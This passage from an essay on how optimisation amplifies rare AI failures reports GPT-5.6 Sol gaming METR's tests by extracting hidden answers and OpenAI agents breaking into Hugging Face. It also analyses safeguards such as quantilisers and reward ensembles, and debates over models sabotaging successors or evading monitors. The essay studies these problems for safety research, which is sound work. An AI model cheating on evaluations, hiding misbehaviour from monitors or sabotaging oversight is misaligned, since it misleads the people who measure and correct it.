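Exploits can also distort tests of AI systems. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The test contains over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

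METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions contained code designed to reveal the hidden tests. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
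|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives 11.3 hours. Transformer notes that this is about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and 270 hours is far beyond what the test can measure reliably. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from GPT-5.6 Sol's results on other tests and from the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of other leading models.

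The evaluation shows how badly a few exploitable tasks can distort a measurement, but it doesn't show that optimisation made cheating more common. METR reports detecting more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up, but gives no rate. It did not compare the model with a less-trained earlier version, and it notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can also affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

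METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was obvious and that OpenAI had reported other misbehaviour found through its own monitoring. METR says it may worry more if later models appear to misbehave much less, because those models may have learned to avoid detection. Training that penalises only detected cheating favours both honest work and undetected cheating. A fall in detected cheating is therefore weak evidence that models are cheating less, unless someone has also measured how much cheating the detector misses.

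In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. A single incident doesn't provide a base rate, so it can't show whether optimisation made such behaviour more likely.

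## Ways to keep a rare failure rare

The right safeguard depends on why the search finds failures. A developer can limit the selection, improve the score, combine several systems, or make single failures recoverable. If wrong programs carried a heavy penalty, the coding models with weak tests did best when limited to a few attempts. In the overlap problem, AlphaEvolve instead needed scoring code that left no numerical error to exploit.

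| Safeguard | What it costs | What it needs | How its failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the selection | Lower scores | Few failures before selection | More failures than the limit allows |
| Improve the score | More data, computing or human judgement | Remaining errors that the search won't find | The score rises while a separate measure of quality stalls or falls |
| Combine several systems | Several times the computing | Systems that rarely fail together | Unanimous wrong answers, which only an outside check reveals |
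| Make failures recoverable | Slower or more restricted use | People who notice each failure and can undo it | Harm that comes to light late, or builds up in small steps |

### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed the quantiliser in a paper for a 2016 workshop. It ranks the options by score and picks one at random from the top fraction *q* of the base distribution. Each option in that fraction becomes 1/*q* times as likely as under the base distribution, and the rest are never picked. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the guarantee that the expected harm is at most 1/*q* times the expected harm of acting on the base distribution. With *q* at 1%, a one-in-a-million failure can rise to at most one in 10,000, however the options are scored.

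If scores follow a normal distribution, choosing a random option from the top 1% instead of the best of a million lowers the average score from 4.9 to 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a failure does. The last three columns give the average score minus the expected harm, assuming that one standard deviation of score is worth one unit and that all the one-in-a-million failures score at the very top.

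| Options kept | Average score | Failure rate | A failure costs 1,000 | A failure costs 10,000 | A failure costs 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | −0.001 | −0.01 | −1 |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.74 | 1.65 | −8.2 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 1 in 10,000 | 2.57 | 1.67 | −97 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.37 | −6.6 | −997 |

If a failure loses 1,000 units, keeping the top 1% gives the best result in the table. If it loses 10,000 units, the best fraction is larger, and keeping the top 3% gives about 1.9. If it loses a million units, every row shows a loss, so the developer shouldn't use the system for this task.

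Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm achieves a higher average score. Best-of-100 also makes no option more than 100 times as likely, but its average score is only 2.51. A developer can come close to a 1% quantiliser by drawing 1,000 drafts and sending one of the best ten at random. Each draft has at most a one-in-ten chance of being sent, so no option becomes more than 100 times as likely, and the average score is about 2.65. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a wiki page, calls the quantiliser more a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build. That seems too pessimistic for choosing among drafts, though it is fairer for a system that acts in the world, because such a system needs a base distribution of actions that are both useful and nearly always safe.

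A system that settles for a good option instead of the best one might still build a ruthless maximiser, since that could count as a good option. A quantiliser is unlikely to build one if the people it imitates hardly ever would. If they would do so in one decision out of a million, a 1% quantiliser does so in at most one out of 10,000.

A quantiliser's guarantee covers only one decision, and MIRI reports that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual actions in a row, each with a base probability of 1%, so that it happens by chance once in a million times. A system that picks from the top 1% of actions at each step could take all three every time. Picking from the top 1% of whole plans instead limits the probability to one in 10,000, but this requires a base distribution over whole plans, including how they respond to events along the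 way.

The guarantee also doesn't hold if large hidden benefits can offset large hidden harms. Suppose 1% of ordinary actions bring an unmeasured benefit of 100 and another 1% bring an unmeasured harm of 100. These cancel out, so the base distribution looks harmless on average, but a 1% quantiliser might pick only the harmful actions.

### Stopping early and staying close

Developers may limit training by stopping it early or by penalising KL divergence from the starting model, because training doesn't produce a ranked list from which they could keep the top 1%. In Gans's example with three outputs, stopping at the right moment would have raised average acceptability instead of lowering it, but finding that moment would have required a measure of acceptability separate from the reward.

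*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation of a general-purpose AI will start to do harm. A trained model never fully satisfies its training objective, because the data are finite, the network can represent only some functions, and training finds only an approximate optimum. The objective is also only a proxy for what the developers want. Whether further optimisation helps or harms then depends largely on whether the gap between proxy and true value has a heavier tail than the true value. Developers can't write down the true value as a formula, so they can't measure that tail. The paper concludes that such systems need a principled limit on optimisation, either by stopping early with a safety margin or by using a model with too little capacity to be optimised further.

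The argument is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show where to set the limit. If nobody can locate the breaking point, nobody knows how large a margin is enough. Early stopping and smaller models also increase two of the errors the argument starts from. The mathematical results behind it cover particular families of distributions. Maier and colleagues infer from the complexity of human preferences, and from the many things a proxy leaves out, that the harmful case is a plausible default, but they don't measure any tails. A ratio limit depends less on such inferences because it requires only the failure rate before selection.

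A KL penalty protects less than a ratio limit and can be hard to set. Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual fixed penalty per token. Once their agent had found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer made much difference, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything. So they built an agent whose total divergence could not exceed a set budget.

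The reward gained for a given KL divergence depends on the method. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) compares best-of-n with PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement learning algorithms, on a summarising task and a safety task. Best-of-n came close to the highest average reward possible for its KL divergence, and both algorithms fell short of it. Best-of-n also cannot make any output more than *n* times as likely as it was, so it is the safer choice for a developer with enough compute for the extra drafts. However, the comparison used the reward that the methods were optimising, so it doesn't show which of them gives the best true quality.

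### Penalties towards an imitator

A penalty for leaving the starting model is only as good as that model. As the experiment with the silent teacher suggested, an agent can stay close to an imitator of people and still move far from the people. Suppose a person never takes a certain action, but the imitator, being unsure, gives it a probability of one in 1,000. The divergence from the person to the imitator is only 0.001 nats, so the imitator is excellent by the usual standard. If an agent copies the imitator exactly, the divergence from the agent to the imitator is zero, but the divergence from the agent to the person is infinite, because the agent sometimes takes the action that the person never takes.

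Cohen and colleagues show why more data barely helps an ideal imitator, one that considers every computable hypothesis about a person's behaviour and gives simpler ones more weight. Any hypothesis that fits the data can be altered so that the person starts maximising the agent's reward once some new kind of event occurs. The event has never occurred, so the altered hypothesis fits the data equally well. The imitator gives it less weight only because it takes longer to describe, and each extra bit halves the weight. If the alteration took 30 bits, an agent could maximise its reward for any length of time after the event and diverge from the imitator by at most 21 nats in total. The real number of bits is unknown, and no existing language model is an imitator of this kind.

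Their remedy is an imitator that is pessimistic about what the person might do. It keeps every hypothesis that is still reasonably plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. In a small example with three hypotheses, this works as follows:

| Action | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the question | 90% | 95% | 92% | 92.3% | 90% |
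| Ask for details | 9% | 5% | 8% | 7.3% | 5% |
| Delete the files | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0.3% | 0% |

An ordinary imitator gives each action roughly the average of the probabilities that the plausible hypotheses assign to it. That leaves a small probability of deleting the files, which an optimiser can amplify. The pessimistic imitator uses the lowest of those probabilities instead, which rules out deleting the files. The lowest probabilities add up to only 95%, so it asks a person for help in the remaining 5% of cases. As long as the true description of the person is among the plausible hypotheses, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. A KL limit relative to the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit relative to the person.

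The drawback is that the system needs help. In earlier work, Cohen and others proved that the cubes of the probabilities of asking for help add up to a finite total, so the system can't keep asking at a constant rate for ever. But the rate may fall slowly. If it shrank only slightly faster than one over the cube root of the number of actions, it would still be about 1% after a million actions.

Nobody has tested this on a language model, because nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently. An ensemble of models could stand in for the set of hypotheses, but where catastrophe is possible, Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend one without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour could limit what a superhuman system achieves.

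### Better scores and reward model ensembles

Making the score more accurate allows strong selection to continue. The most direct method is to have people judge the options the search finds and retrain the reward model on their judgements. A cheaper method is to train several reward models and distrust any option that they score very differently.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this with the design that Gao and colleagues had introduced, in which a large reward model stands in for the true value. They trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a penalty for variance. A hypothetical draft shows why the choice matters:

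| Draft | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Bad, with one large error | 20, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4.8 | 1 | −24 |

Choosing by average score would pick the bad draft, while choosing by lowest score rejects it and would do so even if only one model scored it correctly. But choosing by lowest score also rejects a good draft if one model wrongly gives it a low score.

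In the experiment, when the researchers used the lowest score or the variance penalty, the gold score did not fall in best-of-n with up to 12,500 drafts. With the average, it fell when they deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the training comparisons, which is about how often human judges disagree. Ensembles improved the final gold score over single reward models by up to about 30% with accurate labels and 75% with the mislabelled ones. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods reduced the fall in gold score but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it. A penalty weight of 0.01 was enough, whereas a single reward model needed 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final quality.

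These results were encouraging, but the test conditions were favourable. The deliberate mistakes in the labels followed no pattern, so they gave the five models no shared preference for optimisation to exploit. Human judges may all overrate confident or long answers, and every model trained on their judgements can learn the same bias. The number of drafts also limits what the experiment can show about rare errors, because picking the best of 12,500 drafts could raise an error found in one draft in a billion to at most one winner in 80,000.

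Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduced reward hacking but left several kinds in place, because all the members made similar mistakes. Ensembles protected better when their members had been separate since pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, than when they differed only in later fine-tuning. The five models in the earlier experiment differed only in fine-tuning.

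Newer work has mostly made ensembles more varied or reduced the compute they need. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews several designs. The one that needs the least compute uses one shared network with several small output layers. Giving each member its own set of small added weights takes more compute but resists reward hacking better. Other designs average the weights of several trained models into one, or contain specialised parts and send each prompt to some of them, which usually makes each score slower to compute. Together with the pretraining result, this suggests that ensembles protect better the less their members have in common, so sharing parts to save compute tends to make them less safe.

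Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem by itself. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned to solve school mathematics problems with other models' judgements as its only reward. With several judges, the reward rose more smoothly than with one, and accuracy improved at first. After longer training, the combined reward kept rising while accuracy fell, as had also happened with a single judge. The model had apparently found answers that all the judges rated highly.

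A shared error is also hard to detect by comparing the ensemble's members, because they agree. Disagreement may also be a poor guide to which examples people should label next. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites an earlier study by Gleave and Irving in which choosing examples by disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random. A developer therefore needs occasional judgements of the highest-scoring options, where a shared error would do damage, from a source that the ensemble did not learn from.

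### Several systems and their shared faults

The same difficulty arises when several systems make a decision together. Suppose three systems each fail with probability *p*, independently of one another, and the majority decides. The majority fails with probability

$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3 = 3p^2-2p^3,$$

which is about three in a million when *p* is one in a thousand. Now suppose the systems also share a fault that makes all of them fail once in 10,000 cases. The majority then fails about 103 times in a million, and 100 of those failures come from the shared fault. Using five systems instead of three would cut the independent failures to about one in 100 million, but it would do nothing about the other 100 in a million.

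Search makes the shared fault matter even more. An attacker who tries 1,000 random inputs has a 0.3% chance of defeating three independent systems and a 10% chance of defeating the three with the shared fault. An attacker who knows the fault needs only one input. Real systems do share faults. Other superhuman Go programs had KataGo's weakness, and adversarial examples made for one image classifier often fool others.

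Measuring each system separately doesn't show whether they share faults, and comparing them in pairs may not be enough. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites a proof by Chen that the correlations between pairs don't determine how often all the systems fail at once. Suppose three checkers each miss 1% of bad answers, and any two of them both miss one in 10,000. If all three are independent, they all miss one in a million. But if the third misses every answer that the other two both miss, all three miss one in 10,000. Every pair looks independent in both cases. A developer has to test all three together to find out how often they all fail at once.

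Christiano's *reliability amplification* addresses the harder case where a decision has no single right answer for the systems to agree on. He wanted to build a strong AI system from many calls to a weaker one. If ten calls each go wrong 1% of the time and any one mistake spoils the result, the result is wrong almost 10% of the time. Repeating the construction soon makes failure likely, so he proposed adding a step between repetitions to restore reliability.

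In this step, three copies of the system discuss a decision, and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the procedure picks at random among those with the most votes. Let ε be the probability that a copy is malicious. The probability that two or more are malicious is about 3ε², and the vote then probably fails. The probability that exactly one is malicious is about 3ε. In that case, picking a proposal at random would select the malicious one a third of the time, which would bring the failure rate back to about ε. The procedure therefore helps only if the two good copies recognise the bad proposal more often than chance. If ε is 1%, perfect recognition would cut the failure rate to about 0.03%, and letting one bad proposal in ten through would cut it to about 0.33%.

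Whether the two steps together lower the failure rate depends on where it starts. If each increase in capability multiplies the rate by ten, and the vote works perfectly when only one copy is malicious, then a rate of one in 1,000 rises to 1% and the vote brings it down to 0.03%, so the next round starts from a lower rate. A rate of 1% rises to 10%, the vote brings it down only to 2.8%, and later rounds raise it further. Under these assumptions, repeated rounds lower the failure rate only if it starts below about one in 300.

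The proposal also needs the copies to have similar abilities. A malicious copy that is much cleverer than the other two may persuade them, and three copies are nearly three times as likely as one to include a malicious copy. In a plan with many steps, a copy may have private reasons for its early moves, so the others must understand the plan well enough to continue it. The discussion also takes time that each copy could have spent thinking about the decision.

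Most importantly, voting among copies of a system helps only if the failures aren't concentrated on particular questions. A system that fails once in 1,000 cases may fail at random, or it may always fail on one question in 1,000. In the second case, three copies all fail on the same questions, so voting changes nothing. If each copy fails on a question 90% of the time, voting makes failure more likely, because a majority of the three fails 97% of the time. Voting therefore protects against occasional lapses, but an adversary looking for bad inputs will choose questions on which it doesn't help.

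### Recoverable failures

If no single failure does much harm, a developer doesn't have to keep every failure rare. In *low stakes alignment*, Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. We care instead about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

When the stakes are low, nobody has to foresee the rare inputs. The system may handle one badly, but people see the result and add the input to the training data, so the failure lasts only until the next retraining. Each failure does little harm, so good performance on average is enough, whereas with high stakes a system may need to be right on an input that nobody has ever seen.

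Christiano states the goal formally. Let ρ be the largest difference in value that one decision can make, *k* the number of decisions between a failure and the retraining that corrects it, and *T* the total number of decisions. The system should lose, compared with one that is fully aligned, no more than a constant times

$$\rho\,k\,\sqrt{T}.$$

The loss per decision therefore shrinks as *T* grows. With ρ at $200 and *k* at 100, and ignoring the constant, the loss is at most $20 per decision over a million decisions and $2 over 100 million. This limit is loose, but it includes two things a developer can change, the damage from one decision and the time until correction. If one decision could destroy everything of value, ρ would be as large as the total at stake and the limit would be meaningless.

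Stochastic gradient descent provably reaches a goal of this kind for convex problems, where the error surface is bowl-shaped. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem, but Christiano expects something similar to hold. He had no proof, though he wrote that the experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with this.

The condition fails if an AI system can quickly do something that nobody can undo, such as seizing resources or corrupting the process that would retrain it. Many copies of the system can do this together, because a fault they share can turn thousands of small failures into one large one before anybody retrains them.

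Serious harm is possible even when every decision is low-stakes. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that every large change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. Even there, things could go badly wrong if people couldn't understand what the system was doing, because each piece would look harmless. Retraining corrects only the failures that people recognise, and if they mistakenly approved harmful steps, the system would learn to take more of them. The low-stakes condition therefore removes the need to anticipate rare disasters, but it doesn't solve any of the problems of a faulty score.

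### A choice for the refund program

Suppose the firm in the refund example sends a million replies a month, and the first draft contains a false promise one time in a million. An extra standard deviation of helpfulness is worth 2 cents per reply, or $20,000 a month. The firm also has a separate checker that looks only for refund promises and misses 2% of the false ones in ordinary drafts.

The ratio limit applies to any set of drafts, including false promises that the checker misses. These have a base probability of two in 100 million, so best-of-100 can raise their probability to at most two in a million. This holds however the scorer ranks the drafts, and even if the firm replaces each rejected draft with the next best one. The table shows the worst case for four methods with the checker in use, excluding the cost of writing the drafts.

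| Method | Average score | Most false promises sent per month | Monthly gain if each costs $200 | Monthly gain if each costs $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 0 | 0.02 | −$4 | −$400 |
| Best of 100 | 2.51 | 2 | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Random pick from the best 10 of 1,000 | 2.65 | 2 | $53,000 | $13,000 |
| Best of 1,000 | 3.24 | 20 | $61,000 | −$335,000 |

The firm should choose best-of-100 unless its drafts are almost free. If a false promise costs $200, best-of-1,000 gains about $11,000 a month more than best-of-100 but needs 900 million more drafts, so it is worth using only if each extra draft costs less than about a thousandth of a cent. Best-of-100 pays for itself if a draft costs less than about a twentieth of a cent, and it remains profitable if a false promise turns out to cost $20,000.

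The calculation assumes ordinary customers. Someone who tries many wordings can make a false promise far more common than one in a million, even before any selection among drafts, as Angell and colleagues found when they reworded harmful requests. Generating fewer drafts won't prevent this, and the attacker may also find a wording that gets past the checker. The firm should therefore let only its accounts software, not the program, issue refunds after checking the order, and have a member of staff approve any large one. The firm may still choose to honour a small promise made by mistake, up to a fixed amount per customer.

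Customers who have been promised money usually ask for it, so the firm will hear about most of its failures within days. If the limit of two a month held, the firm would receive six or more such claims in fewer than 2% of months. Receiving that many would suggest that the checker has become worse, the customers' messages have changed, or somebody is attacking the program. The firm could pass all refund questions to its staff until it knew which.

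## Arguments that the danger is overstated

The firm in the refund example can count its drafts and estimate what its mistakes cost. *Optimization Amplifies* concerns AI systems capable enough to find whatever small flaws remain in their training and supervision. Critics doubt that AI development involves this kind of search, or that the result would be fatal if it did. Few of them dispute Garrabrant's arithmetic.

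### People who search for each other's weaknesses

Tax advisers look for loopholes and fraudsters look for careless banks, but Shah observed that societies mostly keep such behaviour within limits without a deep theory of how people think. He wondered whether people could keep doing this, step by step, as AI systems become more powerful.

Bensinger replies that the main difference is how much damage a failure does. For example, suppose a bank's controls miss one attempted fraud in 1,000. If each successful fraud costs $10,000, the bank loses an average of $10 per attempt and can treat this as a business expense. If a single successful fraud would destroy the bank, the same controls leave it with a 63% chance of being destroyed within 1,000 attempts.

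Shah agreed, but still thought that the AI systems people deploy probably wouldn't look like a single agent pursuing particular preferences. He said he couldn't explain this intuition in a comment.

Shah gave part of an explanation in the newsletter itself. If a change made some component of an AI system worse, he expected the system to perform less well, not to cause human extinction. Developers could then evaluate most changes after making them, without a proof beforehand. He pointed out that programs trained by reinforcement learning can do well despite serious bugs. For example, OpenAI Five, a team of neural networks that played the video game Dota 2, learned to beat people even when the code had a serious bug. Shah called this result discouraging for safety. It also weakens his case, because nobody can detect a bug from a system's performance if the performance stays good.

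The balance among people also depends on conditions that may not last. Nobody is vastly cleverer than everyone else, and a trick that fools one auditor may not fool the next. But copies of an AI system share weaknesses, so a trick that works on one may work on all. Contests in which attackers and defenders both keep improving would be better evidence than human history. In Go, new attacks kept working after nine rounds of defence, although they became harder to find.

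### Using each AI system to check the next

In a 2025 online debate about alignment, a commenter proposed extending the balance to more capable systems by using an aligned AI system to help train and monitor a slightly more capable successor, then repeating the process. The commenter thought that existing models were aligned well enough to start from, and cited an experiment in which people with limited expertise, helped by AI, supervised a stronger, misaligned model. The commenter also argued that developers could learn from failures, as engineers learn from a collapsed bridge, because progress is too smooth for a single new model to take over.

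A researcher at Anthropic replied that this was the main hope, but that a misaligned model wouldn't have to take over by itself. It could sabotage safety research and align its successor to itself instead of to people. If each handover from one model to the next has a 1% chance of going wrong in this way, and nobody corrects the failures, the chance of at least one failure in 20 handovers is 18%. If people catch and undo nine failures out of ten, the chance that at least one goes uncorrected is 2%. The plan therefore depends heavily on whether people can still recognise a bad handover afterwards.

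The researcher also argued that AI progress is exponential, so the gap between each model and its successor keeps widening. Another participant objected that the same progress can look exponential in one unit and steady in another. In the Elo system, which chess players use to predict results, a given difference in ratings always means the same odds, and 400 points means about ten to one. From the 1960s to the 2020s, computer hardware became 100 to 1,000 times more powerful each decade, while chess programs gained only about 400 points a decade.

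The most useful measure of supervision would be how often a model catches deliberate sabotage by its successor. The commenter's plan would look promising if that rate held steady over several generations, but the researcher would be right to worry if it kept falling. The researcher said that Anthropic still relied heavily on people to find alignment problems, so the full plan had not yet been properly tested.

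### Systems that don't aim for a high rating

Rare, large errors in a score are dangerous when something searches for the highest score. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued that a well-designed AI system wouldn't search for the highest score, so the evaluator that produces the scores wouldn't have to be free of errors.

Turner and his co-author Garrett Baker compared two imaginary boys. One mother raises her son to care only about what she would judge to be hard work and good behaviour. Another raises her son to care about working hard and behaving well. At first, the boys act alike. As the first boy gets cleverer, he notices flaws in his mother's judgement. She has a crush on his gym teacher, so she gives slightly higher marks to plans that involve the teacher. Eventually he finds that, according to his model of her, scribbling a strange pattern on a blackboard and tilting his head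 would earn ten million marks instead of the usual 8 or 9. The second boy has no reason to look for such a trick, however clever he becomes, because scribbling on a blackboard isn't hard work.

Turner expected a superintelligent planner to exploit its evaluator even if the task were as simple as planting flowers or petting dogs. He blamed the design, in which one part of a system tries to fool another, rather than the complexity of human values. The optimizer's curse is mild in everyday decisions because only a search over an enormous range of plans finds the enormous errors. Someone who chooses among three research projects may pick an overrated one, but the mistake is unlikely to be fatal.

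But training may bring the search back, a possibility Turner set aside because his argument was about how a finished system makes decisions. Developers do train models on faulty scores, and the small model that learned to write "python" instead of doing sums didn't have to want a high score to learn this. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his list of agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky, Christiano wrote that we probably can't build any reward function that we would be happy to have an arbitrarily smart AI optimise as hard as possible. He agreed that training on a reward doesn't generally produce a system that wants reward. But he added that, above some level of ability, systems with very different motives would all score well in training because doing so would preserve their influence, so the score couldn't distinguish the good systems from the bad.

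Training can reinforce only behaviour that the model has already produced, so it may never reach an exploit with a tiny base probability. But a planner that aims for a high rating can work out an exploit that no model has tried and use it at the first opportunity. Turner's approach would prevent that kind of planning, but it wouldn't stop training from reinforcing an exploit that turns up by chance. It also wouldn't help if a developer added another search on top, such as choosing the best of 1,000 responses with a scorer that gives refunds high scores.

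Christiano was most optimistic about training with a reward function that gets smarter along with the AI system. He thought that in almost every field, checking work is much easier than producing it. Turner expected this approach to fail. Checking may be easier when the producer is trying to do good work, but not when the producer knows how the checker works and cares only about its verdict.

To help settle how much of the search survives training, researchers could tell a model about a flaw in its evaluator that training had never rewarded it for exploiting, and measure how often it used the flaw as training continued. GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code during METR's evaluation, but this doesn't settle the question, because the model may have planned for a high score or repeated a habit that training had rewarded.

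### Whether computer security is the right model

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who in 2023 put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 5%, thought computer security was a misleading guide to machine learning. Security engineers face opponents who study a system and react to its defences. The mathematics of training does neither, so Pope thought a security mindset made no more sense for training an AI than for raising a child. He accepted that developers would need that mindset if they had already created a misaligned AI. Shlegeris drew a similar distinction between training and a running model.

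Pope also argued that neural networks tolerate changes that would ruin a rocket. Researchers can often replace one component of a network with another without affecting what it does. A commenter called the comparison with rockets superficial, because researchers don't choose these replacements at random and rockets probably have many modular parts too. This tolerance also concerns ordinary performance, and a network that performs well in ordinary tests can still fail on inputs found by a search. The networks in the spheres experiment made no errors in millions of random tests, but a search found errors close to ordinary points.

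Optimising a score can be enough to exploit its flaws, even though Pope is right that gradient descent isn't directed at harm. AlphaEvolve was maximising a number when it produced functions that made the integration code give wrong results, and nobody had asked it to attack that code. Pope described building an AI that doesn't game its specifications as the real problem for alignment research. He thought researchers had already made enormous progress on it, mostly by starting from large pretrained models.

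Whether it helps to imagine an adversary depends on the kind of search involved. The chance that a training run will produce a harmful model depends on how common such models are among those that score well, and imagining an adversary doesn't help to estimate that. Security thinking is a better guide when strangers can attack a deployed model, or when training can exploit a scorer's errors.

### The head start from human text

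The 2025 commenter made the related argument that current models' behaviour should reduce confidence in older theories of advanced AI. Those theories predicted that advanced AI would optimise ruthlessly, but language models behave more like the many people whose writing they learned from. The commenter expected training on long tasks to make models more goal-directed, but probably not enough to overcome the large amount of good behaviour they start with, especially if other systems monitor them.

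*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* makes a more cautious version of this point. A model trained on human text has to learn early what people mean by helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. It could understand these concepts without acting on them, but learning them so early makes them more likely to shape its motives.

Suppose that, before training on long tasks, a model has a one-in-a-million chance of behaving dangerously. Training has no tendency to make dangerous behaviour more common if it scores no better than other behaviour, but if it scores best, about 20 bits of selection could make it certain. The commenter's optimism therefore requires either that the score doesn't favour dangerous behaviour or that training supplies far fewer than 20 bits of selection towards it, and nobody in the debate measured either.

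The Anthropic researcher worried about the direction of training. Developers might train models to run a company, and the highest scores might go to models that gather resources and resist interference. A pretrained model may be capable of imitating many kind people, but that ability doesn't help if none of them can earn a high score without seeking power. Monitoring might reveal the problem without showing anyone how to fix it, and training a model until the monitor stops flagging problems might only teach the model to evade it. Even so, the researcher thought that current models were quite well aligned, and gave each of the routes to catastrophe under discussion a probability below 50%.

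The evidence from 2026 weakens the commenter's reassurance without refuting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and the break-in at Hugging Face show that AI systems look for loopholes in practice, not only in thought experiments. But neither case shows a system pursuing one goal whatever the consequences. A better test would be to train copies of one pretrained model on long tasks for different lengths of time, then count how often each copy breaks a rule when doing so would help it. The commenter would expect the rate to level off at a low value, while the researcher's argument implies it could keep rising.

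### Breeding for friendliness

Yudkowsky has compared AI training to natural selection, which favoured people who reproduced but left them happy to use contraception. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano called this a relatively weak analogy because developers can deliberately shape what training selects for, and he thought animal breeding was a better one. He expected that people bred for friendliness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) would quite likely show both traits across the current range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly people kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thought it might not break down until far beyond current human abilities.

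The point came up again in 2025, after Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares used the comparison with natural selection in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* answers the book with the example of dogs. Dogs have smaller adrenal glands and less of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, and many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted.

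The essay argues that gradient descent should work even better than breeding. Breeders have to wait for useful variation to appear, while gradient descent adjusts a network's weights directly after each example. A language model can also describe in detail what people want from a companion, a concept that a dog's genes don't contain. According to the essay, though, a superintelligence with a dog's psychology might replace people with better owners. Gradient descent can also have strange effects, such as emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in many other ways.

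*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* gives two replies to the original point. People might learn to game the measures of friendliness, and someone breeding for friendliness could start from friendly people who already exist, but nobody has an aligned superhuman AI to start from.

A member of MIRI's staff, speaking personally, gave a longer reply that used the tiger as an example. A tiger's prey can't easily tell orange from green, so there was little selection against a colour that people find glaring. AI developers similarly select only for what they test, and everything else about a model can vary. Even dog breeders, who start with a familiar animal and a clear goal, couldn't produce the pugs and bulldogs they wanted without also giving them breathing problems.

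A simple model can represent both sides. Suppose friendliness in front of people and friendliness when alone both follow a normal distribution, with a correlation of 0.8. Animals that are 3 standard deviations friendlier than average in front of people will be, on average, 2.4 standard deviations friendlier when alone, so stronger selection continues to help. If flat faces and good breathing instead have a correlation of −0.5, animals whose faces are 3 standard deviations flatter than average will have breathing that is, on average, 1.5 standard deviations worse. As with the noisy scorer, steady improvement depends on the tails, because a correlation that holds among ordinary animals may not hold among extreme ones.

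A critic of the MIRI position replied that gradient descent doesn't pick at random among the many possible networks that may pass a given test. It tends to find simple solutions, and separate training runs often find similar ones. Researchers have shown that networks from different runs can be connected by continuous paths of networks that also perform well, and that models trained on different data can develop matching internal representations. The critic argued that if training were as unpredictable as the MIRI argument suggests, it would be hard to explain why current methods of shaping a model's character work at all.

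The critic did not conclude that alignment is easy. Training might reliably find the simplest behaviour that fits the data, and that behaviour might still be wrong because nobody knew which data to choose. The danger grows when AI systems train other AI systems on more data than people can check. To see which problem matters more, researchers could train several models the same way and compare them on traits the training never tested. If the models differ widely, training is unpredictable in the way the tiger example suggests. If they all share the same bad trait, the data are probably at fault. If they all behave well, that would support Christiano's optimism.

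Dog breeding is also slow, and a breeder can stop at any time, so it nearly meets Christiano's low-stakes condition. Its success is weaker evidence about a programme in which one bad generation could take control from the breeders.

### Slightly wrong values

*Value fragility* is the claim that training a powerful AI system to have almost the right values would not be enough, because a future that one agent optimises intensely will usually be worth very little to another agent whose values differ slightly. Garrabrant's example with 0.499 and 0.501 is a simple counterexample, because optimising for the wrong one loses only 0.002.

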